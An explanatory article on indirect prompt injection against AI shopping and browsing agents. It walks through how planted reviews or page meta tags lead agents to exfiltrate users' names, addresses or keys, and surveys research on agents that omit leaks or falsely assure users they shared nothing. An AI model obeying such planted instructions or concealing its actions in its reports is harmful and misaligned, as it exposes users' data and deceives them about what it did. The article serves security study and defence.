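# How injected instructions make AI shopping and browsing agents leak user data while the user sees normal output

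## How a shopping agent works and how a web page can give it orders

An AI shopping agent is a program that buys things on the web for someone. The user describes what they want in ordinary language, and the agent searches a shop, reads product pages and reviews, fills in the delivery form and pays. The agent runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sellers and customers write much of the text it reads, so an attacker can plant an instruction in a product description or review. The agent may follow that instruction, using the accounts and personal details the user gave it for shopping. For example, it might send the user's name and address to the attacker, then finish the purchase and report that the order is on its way, giving the user no reason to suspect a leak.

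In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that AI agents that buy things for consumers could expose card details, as Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*.

### The agent's loop

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that turns some of that text into actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools and a format for calling them. When the model writes a call in that format, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle of reading, reasoning and acting repeats until the model ends it.

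A shopping agent may have only a few tools. The one in *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026), a study of agent privacy, has five: it can message the shop's own AI assistant, search, view a product, put a product in the cart, and finish. Finishing ends the session with a short report to the user, which is the agent's final answer. The trace is the full record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the content it received. It can run to many pages for a purchase that the final answer covers in a sentence.

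*EComAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for shopping agents, requires the agent to write out its reasoning before every tool call: what it learned from the previous result, how that changes its strategy, and which tool it will call next and why. The agent may take up to 100 steps. It works from the shopper's query, saved profile and answers to follow-up questions, so its input includes personal details from the start.

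Agents that work in a browser follow the same cycle on live websites. At each step, the software sends the model the current page's content and the original task, and the model replies with an instruction, such as to click a particular button (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, *Mind the Web*, 2025). Agents may read the page's underlying code, screenshots of the page, or both. The agent built into the ChatGPT Atlas browser clicks and types inside the user's own browser much as the user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

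Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, put the loop in symbols. Call the user's task $x$, what the agent observes at step $t$ (a page's code, say) $o_t$, and the action it takes $a_t$. The agent $\mathcal{A}$ chooses each action from the whole history so far:

$$h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}, \qquad a_t = \mathcal{A}(h_t)$$

The notation makes the weakness easy to see. Every action depends on the entire list, which grows as the agent works. The user's request is one item in that list, and most of the list may soon be text from web pages.

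### One context for orders and data

A model's context is all the text it processes at a given step. For a shopping agent, this includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the personal details the task requires, and the pages the agent has read.

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website's form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass input to the database so that it can never be interpreted as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands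 from data. David C concluded that developers may never fully fix the problem. Later that month OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in such agents, also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

Developers label each passage in the context as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool such as the browser. They train the model to obey the user's text and to use tool output only as information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such labels and warnings as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary.

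Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined several models to find out why the labels fail, and found that the models judged the source of a passage largely by how it sounded. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on the model. The researchers then took sentences that users had typed to chatbots and labelled them as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76–88% that this was user text, and never more than 20% that it was tool output.

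This misjudgement was associated with actual leaks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the classifier rated the planted command least like the user's text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like it. The four models in the labelling test were of moderate size, however, and it is unclear how far the result applies to the largest models. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, five of six models obeyed a standard injection in at most 2% of attempts, while a more elaborate attack succeeded in 56–70%. The researchers think current models have memorised what familiar attacks look like but still can't reliably identify where a command came from. If they are right, a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail.

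### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on manipulating language models assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves web pages or emails, someone who never touches the user's computer can give the model instructions by planting text where the model is likely to find it. Planted text that the agent treats as an order is called an injected instruction.

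They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications, which could search, open web addresses, handle email and consult an address book. In one demonstration, the injected instruction was to find out the user's real name and pass it on. The chatbot needed no special tool to send the name. Loading a web page looks like reading, but it requires sending a request to the computer that hosts the page, and that request can carry information. Any such message, whether it loads an address or submits a form, is an outbound request. Sending data to someone who should not have it is exfiltration.

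An attacker needs little access to the agent. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the agent's reasoning or alter its software, and can only place content where the agent may come across it, such as a comment, a review or an advertisement. Wang and colleagues limit the attacker further, to product reviews, their ratings and information that sellers supply. They note that a plainly written instruction in a review can be enough. Commercial products have had this weakness too. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the rival browser maker Brave, examines it in Perplexity's Comet browser, and Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) covers several targets, including Claude for Chrome.

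### The confused deputy

Decades before language models, computer security called the underlying pattern the "confused deputy." Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates programmers' code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

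The compiler used its own authority over that file on behalf of the customer, who had no evident authority over it. A confused deputy is a program like this one, with legitimate authority that a party without that authority misuses. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify which master's authority it was using for a given action.

A shopping agent can look up a customer's address, and it also reads reviews written by people who cannot. What else the agent can do depends on the product. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between agents that run as an extension in the user's everyday browser, with access to its logged-in sessions, agents that open a fresh browser on the user's machine, and agents that run on a remote computer. The last two start without the user's logins, although users can log in during a task. This isolation protects the user's bank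 account and email better than it protects the delivery address, which an agent will usually need wherever it runs.

Hardy's solution was to give a program each file together with the permission to use it, so the customer could not have handed over a billing file they had no right to change. David C doubts that anything comparable will work inside a language model and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He therefore advises limiting what it can do.

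### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three: the private data is what they steal, the untrusted content is how they reach the model, and the outside communication is how they get the data out.

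Shopping requires an agent to handle private data, read text written by strangers and send information to websites. The agent needs a name and address for delivery, and often a phone number and a means of payment. To compare products, it has to read what sellers and customers have written. It also has to load pages and submit forms to buy anything, so it cannot do its job without the ability to send data. An email assistant, by contrast, could still summarise an inbox if it were unable to send messages.

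Willison thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three capabilities, usually the ability to send data out. He was still recording new attacks on consumer assistants in July 2026. For a shopping agent, the closest option to removal is an allowlist, a list of the only destinations to which the agent may send requests. Data can still leak this way, because shops have pages where one customer can post text for others to read.

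### A worked example: the coffee grinder

Suppose a shopper asks a browser agent to buy a coffee grinder for less than $80 and have it delivered to their home. The agent has the shopper's name and address on file, and the shop has their card saved. An attacker has posted a review of one well-rated grinder. The review opens with ordinary remarks about the product. The rest is an injected instruction, a passage written for shopping agents that presents sending the buyer's name and address to an outside website as part of placing an order.

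| Step | What the system does | What the shopper sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software places the request, the name and the address in the context. | Their own request |
| 2 | The agent searches the shop and opens the page of a $64 grinder. The reviews enter the context, the attacker's among them. | A note that the agent is comparing grinders |
| 3 | The model takes the injected instruction for part of its task and writes a command to contact the outside website. | The same note |
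| 4 | The software sends the outbound request, with the name and address in it. The attacker's computer stores them. | The same note, or a page that appears for a moment |
| 5 | The agent returns to the shop, puts the grinder in the cart and fills in the delivery form. | A request to approve a $64 purchase |
| 6 | The shopper approves, and the agent pays. | The shop's order confirmation |
| 7 | The agent writes its final answer and stops. | A message that the grinder is on its way |

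The leak is complete at step 4, before the shopper has anything to decide. The approval at step 5 is realistic, since OpenAI designs its agents to ask before they complete a purchase or send an email. But the shopper is approving the right product at the right price, and everything in the right-hand column is accurate. Security researchers call an attack a covert success when it works and the final answer does not reveal it, as happens here.

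The example is invented, but it resembles the attacks researchers test. Wang and colleagues built attacks of this type for a working replica of an online shop, and one of the attacker's goals was to expose personal information.

### Wrong purchases and over-sharing

An injected instruction can also make an agent buy the wrong thing. In a test case that *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reproduces, the user asks for a smart watch, but a product review contains an instruction to buy a different item first. The agent adds a pair of running shoes to the cart and completes the checkout. The user's phone number, address and one-time checkout code all pass through the agent's context, but this attacker wants a sale. The user can notice the purchase from the order, the card charge or the delivery, and can return the shoes. If an attacker copies the user's address instead, the user sees no such signs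 and can't undo the leak.

Agents also disclose too much when nobody is attacking them. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, gave agents shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay along with emails or chat messages that mixed useful facts with irrelevant ones. An agent looking for glucose test strips, to take their illustration, might type into the search box that the customer is recently divorced, or click on a filter that implies it. Over 1,080 runs, disclosure through clicks and navigation was five times as common as disclosure through typed text. (Another language model did much of the counting, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.)

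In those runs the agent over-shared through its own poor judgement, and the information went to the shop the user had chosen. With an injected instruction, a stranger chooses both the data and the recipient. Roh and colleagues found that removing irrelevant details before the agent started raised task success by as much as 17.9%, which makes it an attractive fix for over-sharing. But it would not protect the shopper with the coffee grinder, because the attacker steals the name and address, which the delivery requires.

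## Why the agent's final answer can leave out the leak

In the coffee grinder example, the shopper learns how the errand went from the agent's final answer. If that answer mentions the outside website, the shopper can at least tell that something went wrong. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, examined the traces of successful injections to find out why only some final answers mention the injected action. They found that whether an answer mentions it is strongly linked to what the agent does after that action. An agent that goes back to the user's task before answering usually reports only on that task.

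### Covert and overt success rates

In the set-up that Lee and colleagues tested, the model writes a text $R_t$ at each step $t$ of a $T$-step run. The user receives only the final answer, $r = R_T$, and everything else in the agent's loop stays internal.

Most research on injected instructions reports a single figure, the attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. It says nothing about what the user could have noticed. Lee and colleagues therefore give each run $i$ two marks. The first, $s_i$, is 1 if the injected task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The second, $a_i$, is 1 if the final answer reveals the injected task or its effects, and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ runs, the covert success rate (CSR) and the overt success rate (OSR) are

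$$\text{CSR} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{OSR} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 1\}|}{n}$$

Every successful run falls into exactly one of these groups, so the two rates add up to the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \text{CSR} + \text{OSR}$$

The attack success rate and the covert success rate are both shares of all attempts, including failed ones. A covert success rate of 10% could therefore mean that nearly every successful attack stayed hidden or that few did, depending on how often the attack worked. The chance that a leak stays hidden is the covert success rate divided by the attack success rate.

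### The experiment

Lee and colleagues ran their tests in *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment in which agents do errands with invented accounts. The errands cover office work with email, calendars and files, messaging in Slack, banking, and travel. The injected tasks range from sending a generic email to passing on a two-factor login code. The US standards agency NIST later wrote more, including the theft of a database. According to *AgentDojo-Inspect*, NIST's extended version, the main version now includes the tasks on mass data theft.

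The experiment used 949 pairs of a user task and an injected task, 560 of them from office work. The agents ran on four models: Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tried four existing attacks and one of their own, and counted one run of one pair as an attempt. (They left out one of the existing attacks on Gemini, because it depends on formatting that Gemini doesn't support.)

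AgentDojo's software can check whether an injected task succeeded, but the final answer has to be read to judge whether it discloses the attack. Lee and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge this from the user's request, the attacker's goal and the final answer. GPT-4o marked an answer as overt if, for example, it described an action outside the user's request or named a recipient who appeared only in the injected task.

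The researchers told GPT-4o to choose "covert" in doubtful cases, which could have inflated the covert rate. To check, they had two people and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label the same 500 successful runs. GPT-4o counted 198 covert runs, the people 201 and Claude 214, so there is no sign of inflation. However, the totals could be close even if the labels of individual runs differed.

GPT-4o also had information about the attacker's goal, which a real user doesn't have. In an overt success, the final answer contained a detail that GPT-4o counted as disclosure, but a shopper might still miss it.

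### What the agent does after the injected action

With no defence in place, the existing attacks succeeded 2,087 times, 997 of them covertly and 1,090 overtly. Lee and colleagues sorted the steps of each trace into work on the user's task, work on the injected task, and the final answer. After the injected work, an agent either returned to the user's task or went straight to its final answer. It returned in 67.70% of the covert cases and stopped at the injected action in 70.92% of the overt ones.

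In the same counts, 68% of successful attacks were covert when the agent returned to the user's task, compared with 29% when it stopped after the injected action.

According to Lee and colleagues, the final answer can leave out the leak because it tends to describe whatever the agent did last. An agent that has just changed a password will probably say so, while one that has gone back to adding up the user's spending will report the total.

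The coffee grinder purchase fits this pattern. The leak happens at step 4, before the agent completes the purchase, so the most recent events when it writes its final answer are the payment and the shop's confirmation. Agents read reviews before they buy, so they will normally encounter an instruction planted in a review before most of the purchase is done. If the pattern carries over to shopping, an agent that finishes the purchase is also more likely to leave out the leak.

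Travel is the closest of the four groups to shopping, since the agent compares and reserves hotels, restaurants and cars. Lee and colleagues break down results by group only for their own attack. In travel, 53–87% of that attack's successes stayed hidden, depending on the model, compared with 26–64% in banking. The researchers suggest that banking actions often return a confirmation, which the model passes on to the user. A request that only loads an attacker's web page may give the agent less to report.

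An agent whose final answer leaves out the leak may also have failed to do the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 73.20% of the user tasks without an attack and 39.73% under AgentDojo's standard attack, which poses as a message from the user. A shopper whose grinder never arrives has a reason to investigate, but may well look for a failed order rather than a stolen address.

### Attacks that succeed often but rarely stay hidden

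That standard attack succeeded in 41.83% of runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and stayed hidden in 34.67% of runs, so about 83% of its successes were hidden. Another existing attack, ChatInject, imitates the formatting that separates the speakers in a conversation. It succeeded in 32.14% of runs on Llama 3.3 70B but stayed hidden in only 2.63% of runs, or about 8% of its successes.

Differences between the models could explain some of this gap, but a large gap remains on Llama alone, where the standard attack succeeded in 22.02% of runs and stayed hidden in 11.80%. ChatInject had a higher attack success rate, but the standard attack produced more than four times as many leaks or other harms that the user would not have read about.

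Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast in 544 cases from InjecAgent, a separate set of tests in which the injected task is to steal data. Again on Llama, the standard attack succeeded 200 times, and 108 of those were covert. ChatInject succeeded 250 times, and the agent disclosed every one. These tests normally end at the injected action, so the researchers continued each run with simulated tool results to get a final answer.

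### How defences changed the two rates

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with five defences. The table combines their results for the existing attacks on all four models, with 14,235 runs per row.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Covert success rate | Covert share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.7% | 7.0% | 48% |
| Detector | A separate model screens tool results and blocks suspicious ones | 2.5% | 1.1% | 46% |
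| Warning | The developer's instructions tell the agent to ignore orders in tool results | 10.6% | 4.6% | 44% |
| Delimiters | Special marks enclose each tool result to show that it is data | 14.6% | 7.5% | 51% |
| Repetition | The software repeats the user's request after each tool result | 8.3% | 5.6% | 68% |
| Task Shield | A check blocks tool calls that do not serve the user's task | 2.4% | 1.6% | 67% |

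The detector and Task Shield each prevented more than four-fifths of the successes, while delimiters made almost no difference. Repetition cut the attack success rate by 44% but the covert success rate by only 20%, so the attack success rate alone overstates how much it helped the user. One possible reason is that repeating the request leads a hijacked agent back to the user's task, and an agent that returns to that task tends not to mention the injected one. The remaining successes also came from a different mix of attacks and models, which could explain some of the difference.

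On Qwen3-235B, Task Shield reduced the standard attack's success rate from 37.62% to 11.06%, but more than nine in ten of the remaining successes stayed hidden (10.12% of all runs).

### Weaknesses in the explanation

Returning to the task and staying silent are correlated, but with many exceptions. In about a third of the covert cases, the agent stopped after the injected action and didn't mention it. In 29% of the overt cases, it went back to the user's task and disclosed the action anyway. The standard attack also accounted for 816 of the 997 covert cases, so some feature of that attack might explain both the return and the silence. Lee and colleagues deliberately raised the covert success rate on all four models, which gives their explanation some support beyond the correlation.

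In two of their example traces, the agents followed the same order of steps, but only one mentioned the injected task in its final answer. In both, the user asked for their total spending in March 2022, and the agent fetched the transactions, carried out the injected task and made no further tool calls. The agent running on Qwen3 sent the attacker a payment that named the user's music subscription, but its final answer covered only the spending. The agent running on Llama changed the user's password, and its final answer said so before giving the total. The model and the injected task both differed, and either could have affected the final answer more than the order of the steps did.

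All four models are also old by late 2026, and newer ones seem to resist the standard attack far better. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on ten AgentDojo tasks. The standard attack failed on every model, but the agents acted on ordinary-looking instructions in records written by other people, such as a friend's payment. The attack success rates that Lee and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to how often those attacks would work on current models. It is less clear whether the share of successful attacks that stay hidden has changed, because a model can become harder to hijack without becoming more likely to tell the user when an attack works.

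How well a model resists also depends on what the attacker wants it to do. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on AgentDojo and a second set of agent tasks, allowing three attempts per case. On every model, attacks whose harmful goal stayed close to the user's task succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed goal. In one example of a close goal, the agent writes the announcement the user asked for but includes a private phone number. Sending a delivery address to an extra recipient would be similar.

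### Leaving the leak out and denying it

After leaking a user's address, an agent might say "Your grinder is on its way", which is true but omits the leak, or "I shared your address only with the shop", which is false. Both answers would count as covert under Lee and colleagues' definition, because neither reveals the injected action. Their explanation accounts well for the omission, but it doesn't explain why an agent would make a false statement about what it did.

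Agents normally leave actions out of their summaries, even when nobody is attacking them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports of coding agents with the logs of 5,115 real work sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A shopping agent that summarised in the same way would leave out most of its page loads, and could easily leave out an outbound request to an attacker.

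The result an agent delivers can also leave out its harmful actions. *AgentS4D* (2026), a set of safety tests for workplace agents, recorded 4,461 runs with unsafe behaviour. In 818 of these runs, the delivered result showed no sign of the unsafe behaviour, and in 810 of those 818 the agent completed the task.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of false statements by browser agents. The experiments covered six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and used no injected instructions. The user told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The agent then learned a private fact on one site and did a task on another, where it could choose between an option that revealed the fact and a general one that didn't. It revealed the fact in 4,663 of 7,630 sessions. In 34.5% of those leaks, the agent assured the user in its final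 answer that it had disclosed nothing personal.

In one session, the agent opened a help page for Premium plan subscribers, which revealed the user's plan to the site. It then said it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide". The agent may not have realized that its choice of page disclosed information, in which case the assurance was a mistake rather than a lie. Either way, the user was wrong about their privacy and had no way to tell whether the agent had lied or made a mistake.

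Agents seem to make false statements more often when the user has raised the matter. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review a set of files and explain what they had covered. When agents had skipped files, 52.8% of their reports falsely claimed full coverage and 27.5% did not mention the gap. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) breaks down 172 cases, across ten models, in which agents had broken a rule while working. The agents falsely reported that they had complied in 60 cases and left the violation out in only two. In most of the others they described what they had done, though often without calling it a violation.

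An agent's report can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In an example from *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, the agent placed an order and then noticed a safety problem. It told the user that it had "stopped short of confirming this to Sam". It had held back the email to Sam, but the order had already gone through.

Other studies give quite different rates. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which recreates reported incidents, found that the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6 Luna. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. But *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) found that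 small models that damaged a database mostly admitted it. At least 4% of their reports missed or denied the change, although in 17% of the damaging runs the agent ran out of steps before reporting anything.

Except in a few of the database tasks, the agents in these studies were not under attack, so the figures don't measure how often a hijacked shopping agent would deny a leak. They do suggest that asking the agent is a weak check. If a shopper asks the agent whether it shared their address with anyone else, it might answer truthfully, or it might confidently give a false assurance.

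## Leaks measured in network traffic

An agent's account of its own actions may be incomplete or false, but any data it leaks has to arrive at some computer, and researchers who control that computer can find the leak in its log. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) used this method. The four eBay researchers built an agent and a mock attacker's server, gave the agent malicious web pages to summarise, and counted the requests that reached the server. Requests arrived in 423 of 480 runs, and the researchers report that the agent's final answer looked harmless in 95% of those 423.

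### Instructions in page titles and link previews

Many assistants automatically fetch links that come up in a conversation. The software downloads the page and adds its title, a short description and some of its text to the context so that the model can discuss it. Lan and colleagues call an attack through this step "implicit prompt injection" and treat it as a type of indirect prompt injection in which the user neither asks for the malicious text nor sees it.

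The description usually comes from a meta tag, which is code that describes the page to other software. Some meta tags supply the text for the preview cards that chat apps and social networks show under a link. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of attacks on AI phishing detectors, notes that browsers show only a limited view of a page's title and never display its meta tags. A language model can read both in full. So a shopper who opened the page to check it might see an ordinary product listing.

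Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) found that website owners and others already use this route, though not often. Of the 15,387 injected instructions they confirmed on the web, 213 were in meta tags and eight in page titles. They also had 13 models summarise pages that contained such instructions. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its code. Part of the gap arose because the code was too long for some models to process. Another likely reason is that the code shows where text was hidden. A preview that copies only a page's title or description removes the same clues.

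### The experiment

Lan and colleagues' agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model they hosted themselves. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The agent's context also held brief tool-calling instructions, up to 500 characters from each part of the page, and a secret. In the paper's examples, the secret is an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to identify itself to another. The injected instruction was to send the secret to the mock attacker's server.

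The researchers varied three things:

- The instruction was in the page's title, its meta description, its body text or the text of a link.
- The agent reached the page directly or through a chain of up to three redirects (addresses that forward a visitor elsewhere).
- The instruction asked for the whole secret in one request, or for four pieces in separate requests.

This gives 16 combinations, and they ran each one 30 times. They also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages as a control.

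Their main measure, $P(\text{egress})$, is the share of runs in which at least one request reached the attacker's server ("egress" means outgoing traffic). If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of runs and $c(r)$ is the number of requests that arrived in run $r$, then

$$P(\text{egress}) = \frac{|\{r \in \mathcal{R} : c(r) > 0\}|}{|\mathcal{R}|}$$

The injected instructions produced a request in 88.1% of all 480 runs. Redirects made almost no difference. Instructions in titles and meta descriptions produced a request in 209 of 240 runs, compared with 214 of 240 for body and link text, so text the user would hardly see worked about as well as ordinary page content. The user had asked for the page in every run, and Lan and colleagues did not test the more worrying case, in which the software fetches a link the user has only mentioned.

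No control run sent anything to the attacker's server, which rules out stray traffic as an explanation for the 423 runs. This was expected, because an agent has no reason to contact an address that isn't in its context.

The 95% figure is harder to assess because Lan and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a final answer was harmless, or who or what made the judgement. In Lee and colleagues' tests without defences, 48% of successful attacks were covert. The figures may differ because agents have less to report after a web request than after a payment or a password change, or because the two teams used different standards.

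### From requests to leaks

$P(\text{egress})$ counts any request that reaches the server, including one that carries no secret. A second measure, Leak@$k$, looks at the contents. It is the share of runs in which sensitive data appears somewhere in the first $k$ requests:

$$\text{Leak@}k = \frac{|\{r \in \mathcal{R} : \exists\, i \le k,\ \text{request } i \text{ of } r \text{ contains sensitive data}\}|}{|\mathcal{R}|}$$

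The table converts the reported rates into numbers of runs, with direct and redirected delivery combined. Each place on the page had 60 runs with the secret sent whole and 60 with it split.

| Place of the instruction | Whole: any request | Whole: secret data in first request | Split: any request | Split: secret data in first request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body text | 60 | 60 | 48 | 14 |
| Meta description | 58 | 54 | 39 | 8 |
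| Title | 60 | 58 | 52 | 11 |
| Link text | 60 | 60 | 46 | 30 |
| All (of 240) | 238 | 232 | 185 | 63 |

When the agent sent the secret whole, a request to the server nearly always leaked it, but when the agent split the secret, only about a third of the runs that contacted the server had recognisable secret data in the first request. Across both halves of the experiment, the first request contained secret data in 295 of 480 runs (61%). Later requests may have leaked data in some of the other runs, but the figure of 423 counts runs that contacted the server, so the number that leaked data could be lower.

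Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, reducing the share of runs with at least one request from 99% to 77%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions competed with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that the model had to track the pieces over several steps.

They also found that splitting made each request less revealing, since Leak@1 fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. A request with four characters of a key does reveal less than one with the whole key, but Leak@1 doesn't measure this difference, because their definition counts any fragment as sensitive data. An agent that split the secret perfectly would still score 100%, so the fall must have another cause. Perhaps the agent often sent a first request with no part of the secret in it, or the software that checked the requests did not recognise short fragments.

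The Leak@3 figure for split secrets adds to the doubt. Lan and colleagues report 15.8% for Leak@3 and 26.3% for Leak@1, but Leak@3 can never be lower than Leak@1, because the first three requests include the first one. At least one of these numbers does not follow the definition, so neither is a sound basis for judging how well splitting hides a leak.

It is also unclear how often the attacker would have recovered a whole secret. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces of a secret arrive, but don't report its value. Even in their worked example, the four fragments leave out the last four characters of the key.

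### The defence test

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, where the instruction was in the body text, delivery was direct and the secret was sent whole. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Defence | How it works | Agent tried to send | Request arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Warning | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) says to treat web content as data | 66.7% | 66.7% |
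| Marked-off text | Tags enclose the page text and label it untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and marked-off text | Both of the above | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist | The software blocks every destination that is not on a list | 100% | 0% |
| Address filter | The software blocks suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | The software blocks addresses containing words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
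| Randomness filter | The software blocks long, random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | | 0% | 0% |

The defences that relied on persuading the model did poorly. Marking off the page text had no effect, just as delimiters made almost no difference in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Adding the marks to the warning seemed to help, but only by three runs out of 30, which could easily be chance.

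With the allowlist, the agent followed the injected instruction and tried to send the secret in every run, but the software blocked every attempt. This is a strong argument for a check outside the model, because such a check works even when the model has been fooled.

The 0% figure is weak evidence of how well an allowlist would perform in use, because Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's address that was clearly not on the list. The result was certain as long as the software worked. Rahman and Kim (2026) got the same 0% from an allowlist in their own tests in *The Framing Gap* and state that it holds "by construction". Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send the data through a hacked legitimate website or a trusted site that forwards requests elsewhere. An allowlist also doesn't keep injected instructions out of the agent's context. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026)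 note in *IPI-proxy* that any approved site where an attacker can post a comment or edit a page can still carry such instructions.

The address filter had a similar advantage. It blocked addresses containing words such as "steal" and "collect", and the attacker's address in the paper's examples contains "collect". A real attacker has no reason to use such a revealing word in an address.

The number of runs in which the model tried to send the secret fell from 30 to seven with the keyword filter, and to zero with the randomness filter. These were the most surprising results, because both filters inspect a request only after the model has written it, so a model that doesn't know about the filter should try just as often as before.

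Lan and colleagues suggest that the keyword filter missed the secret because the model sometimes encoded or reformatted it. But a disguised secret would have passed through the filter and reached the server, and they report that no requests arrived. They also suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while the randomness filter is active, but their description of the filter does not explain how the model could detect it.

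The randomness filter would not even have blocked the key in the paper's worked example. It uses Shannon entropy, which is high when a string contains many different characters in roughly equal numbers. If $p_c$ is the share of the string made up of character $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The filter blocks values with an entropy above 4.0. The example key has 20 characters, with two appearing three times each and 14 appearing once, so its entropy is about 3.85. If the experiment used a key like this one, the filter would have let it through, so something else must have kept the requests from arriving. A fault in the test software would produce the same zeros.

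Even if both filters worked as intended, they would offer a shopper little protection, because a name and home address might not trigger either one. The keyword list covers passwords, tokens and other login details, and the randomness filter looks for keys.

### How far the result extends

Lan and colleagues concede that they made the attack easy by putting the secret directly in the context, giving the agent almost no standing instructions and spelling out how to call the web tool. Putting the secret in the context is realistic for shopping, since the agent needs the delivery address, but the sparse instructions are less realistic because developers of commercial agents usually add warnings and other safeguards.

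They nevertheless argue that their results may understate the danger. Their injected instructions were simple, and they expect models that follow instructions better and use tools more reliably to carry out an attacker's instructions more reliably too.

Earlier evidence counts against that argument. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 models, also using the log of a mock attacker's server. The user asked for a summary of a blog post that contained a hidden instruction. To leak a secret, the agent had to look it up in a company database and then load an address containing it. The researchers tried each of 1,068 versions of the attack once on every model. Grok 4 leaked in 72.4% of attempts, while six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked. The researchers found no clear relationship between a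 model's size and how often it leaked, but models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that a company's training methods matter more than size. Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger relative of the model in *Silent Egress*, leaked in 5.2% of attempts, although many versions of the attack were disguised in ways that made them harder for any model to follow.

Results also vary widely for a single model. Rahman and Kim tested the same qwen2.5:7b but told it to send the secret only to one trusted destination. They paired each malicious page with a clean one and counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret on the malicious page and not on the clean one. They identified leaks from the commands the agent wrote, and no data left the computer. The model leaked in 10% of trials with plainly worded attacks and in 62.5% with reworded ones. The wording of the attack and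 the agent's standing instructions can change the result as much as the choice of model.

Rahman and Kim also tried the reworded attacks on the ChatGPT product, which leaked in none of 48 trials. GPT-4o, which they took to be the model behind it, had leaked in up to 100% of trials when they used it directly, without the product's safeguards. But they checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, so they would have missed it if ChatGPT had silently sent the secret to another server.

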